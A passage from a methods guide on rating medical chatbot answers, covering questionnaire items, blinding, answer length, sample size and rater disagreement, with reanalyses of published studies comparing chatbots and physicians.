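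The scores were also high and close together. Every quality had a median of 4 out of 5, and the means ran from 3.77 for empathy to 4.26. Differences between raters were large by comparison. Huang estimated that a caregiver one standard deviation more generous than average had about twice the odds of giving the same answer a higher satisfaction score. That increase in odds is nearly as large as the one associated with an extra point for thoroughness.

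The caregivers' comments were more specific. Of the 415 that Huang classed as negative, 120 were about answers that were too long or slow to get to the point, and 116 were about too little detail. These complaints conflict less than they seem to, because many people who asked for more detail specifically wanted to know what to do next, which symptoms to watch for and when to get help. Others wanted a source they recognised or the reason behind a recommendation. One caregiver called a short answer without explanation "the Temu answer to an Amazon question". Some people also wanted a brief first answer that they could follow up, which none of the eight qualities covered.

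Some features of an answer helped in one case and hurt in another. Caregivers welcomed a disclaimer when an answer dealt with doses or serious symptoms, but some found the same words patronising after a simple factual question. With an item like "Does the answer include a disclaimer?", raters would score both answers the same. "Is the warning in this answer right for this question?" is a better item, although a lay rater can only judge whether the warning seems right.

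### Choosing a response format

Yes-or-no items work best for things that a rater can find in the text, such as a next step or a source. Raters can answer them quickly, and disagreements are easy to trace because one rater can point to the sentence that the other missed. These items work badly for matters of degree, as the Med-PaLM intent scores show. Raters will answer yes to "Is this answer helpful?" for almost any competent paragraph.

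A five-point scale records degree, but people rarely use all of it. Most of Huang's ratings were near the top, where a 4 from a strict rater may mean more than a 5 from a generous one. Every point should have a label, because otherwise raters have to guess what a 3 means. A study should report the share of ratings at each point, because a mean of 4.1 could come from nearly everyone choosing 4, or from many people choosing 5 while a worrying minority chose 1. If a study reports only the top category, its score depends heavily on how extreme the top label is.

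Asking raters to choose between two answers reveals small differences much better than asking them to rate each answer alone. When physicians rated answers one at a time, they judged that 91.7% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 92.1% of physicians' answers agreed with medical consensus. Singhal and colleagues then showed physicians pairs of answers to 1,066 questions, in random order and with the sources hidden, and asked which answer better reflected the consensus. They chose Med-PaLM 2 in 72.9% of pairs and the physician in 11.8%, and called the rest ties. The larger sample helped, but it can't explain a 61-point gap when the individual ratings differed by only 0.4 points.

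A high win rate in paired comparisons doesn't show how much better a system's answers are, or whether they are good. Raters can also see which answer in a pair is longer. Med-PaLM 2's answers were more than twice as long as the physicians', and physician raters said that the human answer omitted more in 64% of pairs. A single item asking "Which answer is better?" would not have shown that they also found more inaccurate or irrelevant content in Med-PaLM 2's answer in 26.6% of pairs, against 14.1% for the human answer.

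Comparing answers in pairs also helps lay raters find faults. If one ibuprofen answer contains the kidney warning and the other doesn't, the omission is obvious even to a rater who knew nothing about the risk. But paired comparisons are a poor guide to how a patient would react, because a patient normally sees only one answer.

Separate items for clarity, actionability and trust can show a developer what to fix. If raters understood an answer but found no next step in it, the remedy is fairly plain. But the scores tend to rise and fall together, so a long list of items may hold less information than it appears to. Each item also has its own way of misleading:

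- Raters who call an answer clear may still have misunderstood it.
- Bad advice can be easy to act on, like the misleading ibuprofen answer in the first section.
- Trust is good only if the answer deserves it. A high trust score for a wrong answer is a warning, so an evaluator should never add trust to a total quality score.

### A longer item set from Google

*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 items for testing a Fitbit chatbot that answers questions about people's sleep, activity and heart data. The items follow the principles of safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation (SHARP).

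| Principle | What raters judged | Answer options | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Level of harm if the user acts on the answer; likelihood of that harm; overall harm | Four or five levels | Clinical |
| Helpfulness | How helpful the answer is; how good it is overall | Five levels | Generalist |
| Accuracy | Whether the chatbot misunderstood the question; factual errors; a recommendation that could improve health or knowledge | Yes or no | Mainly generalist |
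| Accuracy | Agreement with scientific or medical consensus | Supported, opposed, no consensus, or two options for answers with nothing to check | Clinical |
| Relevance | Whether the answer deals with every part of the question | Fully, partially, not at all | Generalist |
| Relevance | Whether the answer draws on personal data | Yes or no | Generalist |
| Personalisation | Correct use of stored data; suitable tone | Yes or no | Generalist |

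Winslow and colleagues' questions improve on the Med-PaLM items. For intent fulfilment, raters judged separately whether the chatbot understood the question and how much of it the answer covered, with a middle option for coverage. They rated helpfulness on a scale with five labelled levels. Fifteen physicians and scientists, not the 18 generalist raters, judged safety.

A few items still have problems. The coverage item defines "comprehensively" as "clearly and directly", so a rater could choose "partially" because the answer was incomplete, confusing or rambling. Generalists can check a factual claim about last week's step count against the data, but not a claim about a medicine. The set also has no item on trust.

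Winslow and colleagues tested how instructions affect agreement between raters, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With detailed guidelines, which defined the terms and gave examples of good and bad answers, the median alpha was 0.75. Without them it was 0.05. In a separate comparison, practice with immediate feedback raised alpha from 0.22 to 0.80. The response format mattered much less. Yes-or-no items had a median alpha of 0.28 and rating scales had 0.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.151). Winslow and colleagues prefer yes-or-no items where possible, but their data only weakly support this.

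Raters need definitions and practice for items about what is in the text, such as whether it contains a factual error, because they should agree on these and training helps them do so. For items about their own opinion, such as whether an answer is helpful, they should get only an explanation of the scale. Training patients on examples of "helpful" answers replaces their opinion with that of whoever wrote the examples. Patients may disagree because they need different things, and the study should record that disagreement.

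### A short item set for the ibuprofen question

The eight items below apply these lessons to individual treatment questions. Raters read the question and a sentence stating what the person wanted to know. They then read one answer and complete the items in order, without going back.

1. How much of what this person wanted to know does the answer deal with? (All, part, none)
2. How helpful would this answer be to this person? (Not at all, slightly, moderately, very, extremely)
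3. How much would you trust this answer? (Not at all, slightly, moderately, very much, completely)
4. Is there anything in the answer that you did not understand? (No; yes, and copy it here)
5. Can you find a next step in the answer? (Yes, no)
6. Can you find a reason for the main advice? (Yes, no)
7. Which of these details from the question does the answer take into account? (Tick all that apply from a list)
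8. What else would this person need to know? (Write in)

The opinion questions come first because the later items show raters what to look for. Someone who has just searched an answer for the woman's medicines will judge its helpfulness differently. Once they have rated one answer, raters will still know what the later items ask about, so a study with enough people could give items 1 to 3 to one group and the rest to another. Patient raters who bring their own questions should see "you" in place of "this person".

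For item 7, the researchers list the relevant details before they see any answers. For the woman with the sore knee, these are her age, the lisinopril and the diuretic. Lay raters can use the item to notice some clinical omissions because they only have to compare two texts. The researchers would leave the item out for a general information question.

The first answer to score is the misleading one from the first section, which called two weeks of ibuprofen reasonable and gave a dose. The second is a more careful answer:

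> I recommend not starting ibuprofen until you have spoken to a pharmacist or doctor. Taking it with lisinopril and a diuretic can damage the kidneys, and the risk is greater at 72. Two weeks is also too long to take ibuprofen tablets without a doctor's advice. A pharmacist can tell you whether paracetamol would suit you instead, and will want to know which diuretic you take.

These are invented but plausible scores from one attentive lay rater who sees the answers on different days:

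| Item | Misleading answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deals with what she wanted to know | All | Part |
| 2. Helpful | Very | Moderately |
| 3. Trust | Very much | Very much |
| 4. Anything not understood | No | No |
| 5. Next step | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Reason for the main advice | No | Yes |
| 7. Details taken into account | None of three | All three |
| 8. What else she needs to know | "Nothing" | "What can she take tonight?" |

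The misleading answer scores higher on the two Med-PaLM qualities, and the two answers score the same on trust, clarity and the next step. Only items 6 and 7 favour the careful answer, and averaging all the items could easily hide this difference. The evaluator should therefore report each item separately, and send any answer that ignores a listed detail to a clinician first.

The comment on the careful answer is also useful. The woman is in pain now, and the answer leaves her without a painkiller until she reaches a pharmacist. A developer could improve the answer by having it suggest that she phone a pharmacy today, or mention paracetamol earlier.

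Item 7 does not check whether the advice is correct. If a chatbot wrote that ibuprofen is fine for a 72-year-old woman taking lisinopril and a diuretic, a lay rater would correctly tick all three boxes. This answer might even earn more trust than the original misleading one, because it seems written for her.

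## Recruiting raters, hiding the source and setting the sample size

The choice of raters determines what researchers can claim from a study. They can claim that patients found the answers helpful only if patients rated them, but the best-known comparison of ChatGPT with doctors had no patients among its raters.

### Patients, caregivers, online panels and clinicians

An earlier French trial did ask patients. In late 2018, Bibault, Chaix and colleagues (2019), in *A Chatbot Versus Physicians to Provide Information for Patients With Breast Cancer*, randomly assigned 142 women with breast cancer to read answers to 12 common questions, half from a chatbot called Vik and half from a committee of cancer doctors. Vik worked out what a patient was asking and assembled a reply from modules of checked information; it was not a large language model. The women never conversed with Vik, because the researchers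 chose the questions from its records and displayed the full answers.

The women scored the information from 1 to 4 on a questionnaire adapted from one for cancer patients. The average score was at least 3 for 49 of the 71 women who read Vik's answers and 46 of the 71 who read the doctors'. The raters were patients, but not typical ones, since they came from a patient association's mailing list and had a mean age of 42. The company that made Vik also hosted the data and is listed among the authors' affiliations. The trial supports only the claim that women in an online patient group were about as satisfied with Vik's prepared answers as with doctors' answers.

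*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), which made headlines, compared ChatGPT's answers with volunteer doctors' replies to 195 questions on a Reddit forum. Five health professionals, all co-authors of the paper, preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, but they did not check the answers for accuracy. The volunteers' replies were also brief and a weak standard for comparison. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors compared similar Reddit replies with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in nine of ten areas at least 45% of their ratings of the Reddit replies were negative.

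In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) showed 65 of the same questions to lay people recruited online in the US, who, like the professionals, rated ChatGPT's answers higher. But these people were imagining that they had the problem. The researchers also dropped 1,030 of the 2,484 recruits for failing an attention check, forgetting who had supposedly written the answer, or summarising the question inaccurately. These exclusions make the data cleaner but the sample less like real patients, many of whom read carelessly.

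| Raters | What their scores can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | Whether people with this condition find the answers helpful | Volunteers may be younger or better informed than other patients |
| Caregivers | Whether the answers help someone looking after a patient | A caregiver may want to know different things from the patient |
| Online panel | How members of the public react to the text | They have no symptoms, medicines or decision of their own |
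| Clinicians | Whether the answers are accurate, complete and safe | They can only guess what a patient would find helpful |

Results can depend on which people are chosen, even within one row. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers from AMIE, a medical AI system, with reference answers by human authors. Residents, the most junior, preferred AMIE's answers in 67% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and consultants in 36%. The overall figure was 52.7%, which would change with a different mix of doctors. A study should therefore report the seniority and specialty of its clinicians. For patients, it should report at least their age, education, condition and how the researchers found them.

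Patients can also favour the chatbot. Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, collected 200 questions from people having weight-loss surgery or considering it. In a survey of 189 such patients, 64.9% preferred the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18.5% preferred the surgeons'. An expert had first reviewed all the answers and marked 13 of GPT-4o's for correction, one of them as potentially dangerous. The result applies to chatbot answers that an expert has checked.

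Two studies from August 2026 show that the number of raters is a poor guide to a study's quality. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026) had 224 raters, and 88.8% of them tended to score ChatGPT's answer above a physiotherapist's. But the study used only one question, so the result is about two particular texts. Everyone read the physiotherapist's 55-word answer first and ChatGPT's 290-word answer second. Many of the raters also weren't lay people, since 37% had a degree in a health field.

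*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) had only 15 lay raters but a better design. Each person rated answers to 15 questions that a patient or family might ask in intensive care. The order was random, the source was hidden, and the physicians and ChatGPT had similar instructions. The lay raters' median empathy score was 3.3 for ChatGPT and 3.0 for physicians, and the main analysis found no significant difference. Physicians' revisions of ChatGPT's drafts scored 4.1. The study is weak evidence about families because the scenarios were invented and the raters weren't relatives of real patients, but it suggests that ChatGPT's large lead over forum replies may shrink when doctors take time over their answers.

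### What blinding hides and what it removes

Ruben and colleagues also measured how much the stated author of an answer affects trust in it. They told some participants the truth about who wrote the answer and misled others. The table gives the average trust scores out of 5.

| | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| A physician wrote it | 3.12 | 2.76 |

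The physician label added 0.36 points to either text, while ChatGPT's text scored 0.82 points higher under either label. A study without blinding would mix these two effects. But people who use a chatbot know where its answers come from, so blinded scores show which text readers prefer and may overstate how much they would trust the chatbot's text in use. A study that has the resources to measure the effects of both label and text should randomise the label, as Ruben and colleagues did, and tell participants the true source afterwards.

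Blinding usually means removing phrases like "I'm an artificial intelligence", labelling the answers A and B, and randomising their order. Removing such a phrase is a problem when it is also a warning. Vedder and colleagues deleted statements that the answer came from an AI and drew on general knowledge, a limitation patients ought to know about. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, German researchers removed phrases such as "I am not a physician" and also told ChatGPT to write as if it were one. Role instructions like this can change the content. When Vedder and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a bariatric expert, it advised a patient who wanted to fast for Ramadan to make a plan with "a nutritionist and myself".

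Editors should remove words that identify the writer but keep every limitation, expression of doubt and suggestion to see someone. For example, a chatbot might tell the woman with the sore knee, "I'm an AI and can't see your kidney tests, so check with a pharmacist before you take ibuprofen." Changing "I'm an AI and can't" to "I can't" keeps the warning. Deleting the whole sentence would make a cautious answer misleading, and the raters would judge something the chatbot never wrote. A clinician who isn't one of the raters should compare the original and edited answers, and the study should publish both. If many answers need editing, a random group of raters can score the originals to show how much the edits changed the scores.

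Selecting which answers to rate can do similar damage. Ruben and colleagues left out replies that asked the patient for more information, because these implied that the conversation continued. For a question like the one about the knee, this rule may exclude the best replies.

Researchers also need to check whether the blinding worked. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) removed revealing phrases from ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines that health professionals had sent to a German hospital service. Their three raters still recognised the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 attempts. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), only 53.8% of 275 Australians correctly identified which of two consultation summaries an AI had written, which is close to guessing. Most preferred the AI's summary, regardless of which summary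 they thought the AI had written. But the study used only one pair of summaries, so the guesses may depend on a few quirks of wording.

The simplest way to check whether the source stayed hidden is to ask raters "Who do you think wrote this?" after they give their ratings, with "not sure" as an option. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, recorded such a guess for every rating. These guesses need careful interpretation because a rater may guess "chatbot" after deciding that an answer is unusually kind or unusually bad. Dropping raters who guessed correctly would therefore bias the sample, so it is better to keep everyone and report the scores separately for each guess.

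### Length and style

Length, which may have helped Med-PaLM 2's scores, is probably also the most obvious clue to the source. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, the forum doctors' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. The raters preferred ChatGPT in 78.6% of all evaluations, in 71.4% when the doctor's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. The longest quarter started at 62 words, so most of those replies were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's, and the data don't show which the raters would have preferred at equal length.

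Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, tried to equalise answer length by telling three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the doctors' average. GPT-3.5 averaged 136 words, GPT-4 averaged 140 and Claude averaged 198. Oncologists rated the quality of the doctors' answers 3.00 out of 5, GPT-3.5's 3.25 and GPT-4's 3.52, so two chatbots scored higher than the doctors at nearly the same length. Longer answers can also be rated much worse than shorter ones. In the German medicines study, ChatGPT wrote more than twice as much as the physicians, and each rater preferred the physicians' answer at least 97% of the time.

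Formatting may explain some of the apparent effect of length. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians compared answers from different models, and the answers they preferred were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. When the researchers accounted for style, length no longer predicted preference, but bold text and lists did. Manner also matters. Trained coders who didn't know the sources rated how hurried the answers seemed, and gave the forum doctors 2.42 out of 3 and ChatGPT 1.11.

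Raters may also reward text they don't read. In a small user study in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people tended to skim the longer answers and overlook the chatbot's questions, yet they said they valued the length.

There are four main ways to deal with length and style, and each has a cost:

- **Set a common length.** Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply. This is fairer to the human, but it tests a version of the chatbot that few people see.
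- **Use the same plain formatting.** This removes bold text and headings as clues. It also removes a real advantage if headings help patients to find the warning.
- **Adjust for word count in the analysis.** Guo and colleagues did this and found no sign that length explained their chatbot's higher scores. The method needs short and long answers from both sources, which Ayers and colleagues mostly didn't have. It can also adjust away a real benefit, because an answer may be longer precisely because it includes the kidney warning.
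- **Write short and long versions of each answer.** A clinician checks that both versions contain the same facts, and raters see one at random. This measures the effect of length directly, at the price of more writing and more raters.

Evaluators should test the chatbot's ordinary answers to learn how people react to it as it is, and add the short and long versions if they want to know why people prefer it.

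### How many ratings a comparison needs

The Med-PaLM results show the arithmetic. Lay raters called 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful and 91.1% of the clinicians', a difference of 10.8 points. Each source had 140 ratings. The first step is to work out the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the study:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

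Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and n is the number of ratings per source. The standard error is √[(0.911 × 0.089 + 0.803 × 0.197)/140], or 4.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about 3 to 19 points. The clinicians' lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be trivial or very large.

For intent, Med-PaLM scored 94.4% and the clinicians 95.9%. The same calculation gives a difference of 1.5 points, with an interval from about −4 to 7. These results are compatible with Med-PaLM being slightly better than the clinicians or clearly worse, so it would be correct to report "no significant difference" but not that Med-PaLM is "as good as clinicians".

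The next step is to ask how many ratings a new study would need. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that if the difference is real, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For intent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0922 / 0.015², or about 3,200 ratings per source. For helpfulness, it gives about 160, slightly more than the Google team had. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed, because the difference is squared.

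Evaluators should decide before the study what difference would matter to patients. If only a gap of 5 points or more below the clinicians' 95.9% would change a decision, about 380 ratings per source would be enough. Few evaluators should collect the 6,400 ratings needed to detect a gap of 1.5 points. To show that a chatbot is no worse than clinicians, they should set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance and check that the confidence interval for the difference excludes any larger one. Bibault and colleagues set this limit at 10 points.

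All these figures assume that the true proportions match the guesses in the formula and that the ratings are independent of each other. The second assumption is more likely to fail. The intervals are also approximate, because there are only six to eight failures per source on intent.

### Why 140 ratings from five people are not 140 opinions

Five people supplied the lay ratings of Med-PaLM. A rater who was generous to every source would have little effect on the comparison, provided that each person rated a similar share of answers from each source. But a rater who preferred one source's style would skew it. Someone who likes reassuring detail, for example, may favour the same source in 28 ratings that all reflect that one preference.

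The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person for each source and ρ is the part of the correlation between one person's ratings that doesn't cancel when sources are compared. With 28 ratings each and a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect is 2.35, so 140 ratings give about as much information as 60 independent ones. The interval for helpfulness then widens to about −2 to 23 points and no longer excludes zero. The true ρ is unknown, and five people are too few to estimate it well.

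The French trial's result is much less certain when each woman, rather than each rating, counts once. Bibault and colleagues reported that Vik's success rate was 3 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 0 to 7. That width is about right for 1,349 independent ratings per group, the number 71 women would supply by answering 19 items each. But one woman's 19 answers are closely related. If each woman counts once, Vik's lead is about 4 points, with a 95% interval from −11 to 20. Vik still narrowly passes the trial's own test, which used a 90% interval and allowed a lower limit of −10, because the recalculated limit is −9. The P value is about 0.04, while the published one was below 0.00000000000001.

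In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* (Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors who weren't heart specialists compared a chatbot's answers with cardiologists' answers to 71 questions about a heart disease. They preferred the chatbot in 81.1% of 710 evaluations, with a published interval of 78.1% to 83.8%. But one doctor chose the chatbot 31.0% of the time and another 97.2%. Even if the other eight had all chosen it equally often, an interval that treats the ten doctors as the sample would run from about 68% to 94%, which still puts the chatbot ahead but is much wider than the published interval.

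Questions need the same treatment as people, because a chatbot may do well on some and badly on others. If each rater scores both answers to a question, the standard error of the average difference is roughly:

√(V_raters/R + V_questions/Q + V_noise/N)

R, Q and N are the numbers of raters, questions and pairs of ratings. The first two V terms measure how much the preference for one source varies between people and between questions, and the third covers all other variation, or noise. The table assumes that this preference, on a five-point scale, has standard deviations of 0.5 between people, 0.5 between questions and 1.0 for noise. These values are invented and should be replaced with estimates from a pilot study.

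| Design | Pairs of ratings | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, 140 questions, one rater per question | 140 | ±0.48 |
| 5 raters, 140 questions, three raters per question | 420 | ±0.46 |
| 50 raters, 140 questions, one rater per question | 140 | ±0.23 |
| 224 raters, 1 question | 224 | ±0.99 |

Having the five raters judge three times as many pairs barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 140 pairs across 50 raters halves it. The design with the most raters is the worst because they all judge the same question. The margins of error for five raters are too small because 1.96 is too low a multiplier for so few people.

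Pairing, or giving both sources the same questions, reduces the number of questions a study needs. The comparison depends only on the questions where one source succeeds and the other fails, and there are fewer of these when both sources fail on the same hard questions. If the two sources failed independently, such questions would make up about 9% of the total, and the study would need about 3,200 questions to detect a gap of 1.5 points on intent. If they made up 4.5%, it would need about 1,600. The Google team gave every source the same 140 questions, so it could have gained this advantage by analyzing the results question by question. A study can get most of this gain without showing raters the two answers side by side, because the same person can rate them on different days.

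A mixed model, like the one Huang fitted to caregivers' ratings, handles these patterns together. Kokita and colleagues used one to check their main analysis and got a different result. The main analysis averaged each lay rater's scores and compared the ranks, and it found no significant difference in empathy between ChatGPT and the physicians. In the mixed model, ChatGPT scored 0.22 points higher, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.40. A third analysis, which counted only scores of 4 or 5, again found no significant difference. A result that depends this much on the choice of analysis shouldn't be presented as a main finding, and researchers should name their main analysis before they see the data, as Kokita and colleagues did.

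Their mixed model also allowed raters to differ in generosity but not in how much they preferred one source. The main model used by Guo and colleagues, who had six clinician raters, has the same limitation, so the intervals in both studies are probably too narrow. Adding random slopes would address this by letting the gap between sources vary from person to person and from question to question, but this needs dozens of raters to work well.

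### When raters disagree

With several raters per answer, researchers can also measure how much the raters agree. One common measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise. In the study by Kokita and colleagues, the ICC was 0.28 for lay ratings of empathy and 0.12 for health professionals' ratings of medical validity. One person's score is therefore weak evidence of how a particular answer compares with others.

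Averaging scores from several raters makes them more reliable. If the ICC for a single rater is known, the reliability of an average from k raters is k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]. With an ICC of 0.28, three raters give 0.54 and ten give 0.80. An evaluator who only wants to compare two sources overall can use few raters per answer and many questions, but picking out the worst answers for repair takes about ten raters per answer.

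Low agreement can mean different things for different items. The three doctors in the German medicines study agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha 0.94). Their agreement was much lower on whether an answer contained an error (0.49), and worse than chance on the quality of the answer's language (−0.16). The specialist found errors in 39 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, and one of the junior doctors found errors in 23. When raters disagree about an error, at least one of them is usually wrong, so someone should check the disputed claim against a reliable source, because averaging the votes could hide a dangerous mistake that only the specialist noticed.

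Disagreement about helpfulness may instead reflect raters' different needs. For example, the careful answer to the knee question sends the woman to a pharmacist. A rater who lives above a pharmacy might give it a 5, while one who is housebound and in pain might give it a 2. Both ratings could be right for the rater's own situation, but their average of 3.5 would fit neither.

To tell differing needs from careless rating, researchers can ask each person to score a few answers again a week or two later. People who repeat their own scores but differ from one another probably have stable preferences. If people's own scores change at random, the item or the instructions need revising. Researchers should also ask about circumstances likely to matter, such as other medicines, past kidney problems and access to a pharmacist, and decide in advance which groups to compare. A study needs about four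 times as many people to detect that the gap between two sources differs between two equal groups of raters as it does to detect an overall gap of the same size. A smaller study can still report the spread of scores and the comments explaining the lowest ones.

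## Comparing general information with individual treatment questions

Lay raters may like a chatbot's explanation of a disease but distrust its treatment advice. To test this, researchers need to compare the chatbot with the same human standard on both kinds of question. Otherwise, a low score on treatment questions could mean that those questions are hard for everyone.

### 4,257 messages from people with cancer

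Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, made this comparison with real messages. Seventeen oncologists across China supplied 4,257 records of written consultations from 2020 to early 2024. Each record contained the patient's questions, some personal and medical details, and the oncologist's replies. The researchers entered the patients' side of each consultation into OpenAI's GPT-4, without telling it how to answer, and collected its replies.

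Twenty people having cancer treatment rated the replies for trustworthiness, completeness and empathy, with two people rating each record. Three other oncologists judged accuracy, completeness, safety and empathy. The replies appeared in random order, and the researchers had removed the chatbot's disclaimers and its advice to consult a professional.

One clinician sorted the records into two groups. In the 2,364 "patient education" records, patients wanted an explanation. In the 1,893 "medical decision-making" records, they wanted help deciding on treatment, sometimes as well as an explanation. The decision-making group fits the definition of individual treatment questions fairly well. But the education group is not a set of general information questions, because it includes patients who asked what was causing their headaches or what their own scan showed. The study therefore compares requests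 for explanation with requests for treatment advice, and the right answer to either can depend on the patient's history.

| | Education: physicians | Education: chatbot | Decisions: physicians | Decisions: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients: at least moderately trustworthy | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| Patients: at least moderately complete | 84.3% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| Patients: average empathy (1–5) | 3.70 | 3.64 | 3.94 | 2.56 |
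| Oncologists: average empathy (1–5) | 2.48 | 4.01 | 3.13 | 3.43 |
| Oncologists: fully complete | 93.6% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| Oncologists: contains an error | 4.9% | 7.6% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Oncologists: could cause harm | 3.6% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 2.9% |

The empathy averages are calculated from the published counts, with "poor" as 1 and "excellent" as 5. According to the paper's abstract, patients found 860 of the chatbot's decision answers at least moderately trustworthy, but the detailed results add up to 960, the number that matches 50.7%.

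Patients trusted the chatbot and the physicians equally for explanations, but they trusted the physicians more for treatment decisions, by 43 points. The chatbot's share was 27 points lower for decisions than for explanations, and the physicians' share was 16 points higher. More than a third of the gap therefore comes from physicians doing better on decisions than on explanations. The physicians may have put more effort into their replies about decisions, since the reviewing oncologists also gave those replies higher empathy scores.

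There were only twenty raters, but a few harsh ones could hardly have produced a gap this large. Even if the gap had a standard deviation of 30 points across raters, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points. However, the raters were less representative than the messages. They were aged 29 to 63, volunteered from a pool of 76, and had all exchanged messages with oncologists before, so they may have been used to how doctors write.

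For explanations, patients rated more of the chatbot's answers than the physicians' at least moderately complete, but they rated only 5.8% of the chatbot's answers fully complete, compared with 11.2% of the physicians'. For decisions, they rated more of the physicians' answers complete at both levels.

Bai and colleagues report that the reviewing oncologists found the chatbot more empathetic than the physicians, while patients consistently favoured the physicians. Both panels rated the chatbot less favourably against the physicians when patients wanted a decision rather than an explanation. The chatbot's lead in the oncologists' ratings shrank from 1.5 points for explanations to 0.3 for decisions. The patients' preference for physicians was strong only for decisions. For explanations it was 0.06 points out of 5, and patients rated more of the chatbot's answers "good" or better (92% against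 84%).

Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists took extra material, such as words of comfort and reminders about check-ups, as a sign of empathy, while patients had trouble finding the main point. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask the patients to explain their scores.

### The error counts don't follow the patients' ratings

Bai and colleagues conclude that the chatbot is good at patient education but can't replace physicians in making medical decisions. The patients' ratings fit this conclusion much better than the oncologists' error counts do. The oncologists found errors in 7.6% of the chatbot's education answers and 3.1% of its decision answers. Physicians also made fewer errors on decisions than on education, and the chatbot made about 1.5 times as many errors as physicians on both types of question (180 against 117 for education, and 59 against 38 for decisions).

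The paper nevertheless reports a significant difference in accuracy for decisions (P < .001) and none for education (P = .39). These P values don't match the counts. Bai and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares each count with the number expected if the two sources were equally good. In the education group, the oncologists called 109 of the physicians' answers and 167 of the chatbot's "partially accurate", so the expected number for each is 138. These two counts contribute 2 × 29²/138, or 12.2, to the chi-square statistic. With the other categories the total is 14.3, which gives a P value of .0008. The same calculation gives a different result from the published one for every measure except empathy, for which the researchers used another test:

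| Oncologists' judgement | Education: published P | Education: recalculated P | Decisions: published P | Decisions: recalculated P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | .002 | < .000001 | > .99 | .27 |
| Accuracy | .39 | .0008 | < .001 | .095 |
| Safety | .98 | .07 | .08 | .007 |

The chi-square test isn't ideal here, because it treats the two sets of answers as unrelated when both sources answered the same messages. McNemar's test is better suited to paired answers. It uses only the messages on which one source made an error and the other didn't:

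χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of messages on which only the chatbot was wrong, and c is the number on which only the physician was wrong. The paper doesn't give b and c, but its error totals set a minimum for the statistic. For education, b − c is 180 − 117 = 63, and b + c is at most 180 + 117 = 297. The statistic is therefore at least 13.4, and P is at most .0003. For decisions, P is at most .033. So the chatbot probably made more errors than physicians in both groups, and the evidence is stronger for education. All these P values are somewhat too small, because only 17 oncologists wrote the physicians' replies.

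The safety ratings give Bai and colleagues' conclusion more support. The oncologists judged that 115 of the chatbot's education answers could cause harm, compared with 85 of the physicians'. For decision answers, the numbers were 54 and 28, so the ratio of chatbot to physician answers rose from 1.4 to 1.9, though that rise could easily be due to chance. The abstract says that 3.12% of the chatbot's decision answers and 2.01% of the physicians' could lead to adverse outcomes, but those are the error rates. The shares based on the safety ratings are 2.85% and 1.48%.

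A low error count doesn't prove that the treatment advice was sound, since the two oncologists who reviewed the answers may have missed errors. Each had 8,514 answers to judge. If they finished within the study's two months, each averaged about 140 answers a day with no days off.

The oncologists who reviewed the answers also didn't know the patients. Bai and colleagues point out that people often leave out their treatment history when they write to a doctor who already knows it. If someone having chemotherapy mentions only nausea, the chatbot may suggest a change of diet, and a reviewer who doesn't know about the chemotherapy may see nothing wrong. The reviewers may therefore have missed the errors that matter most in individual treatment questions.

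### Question type and difficulty

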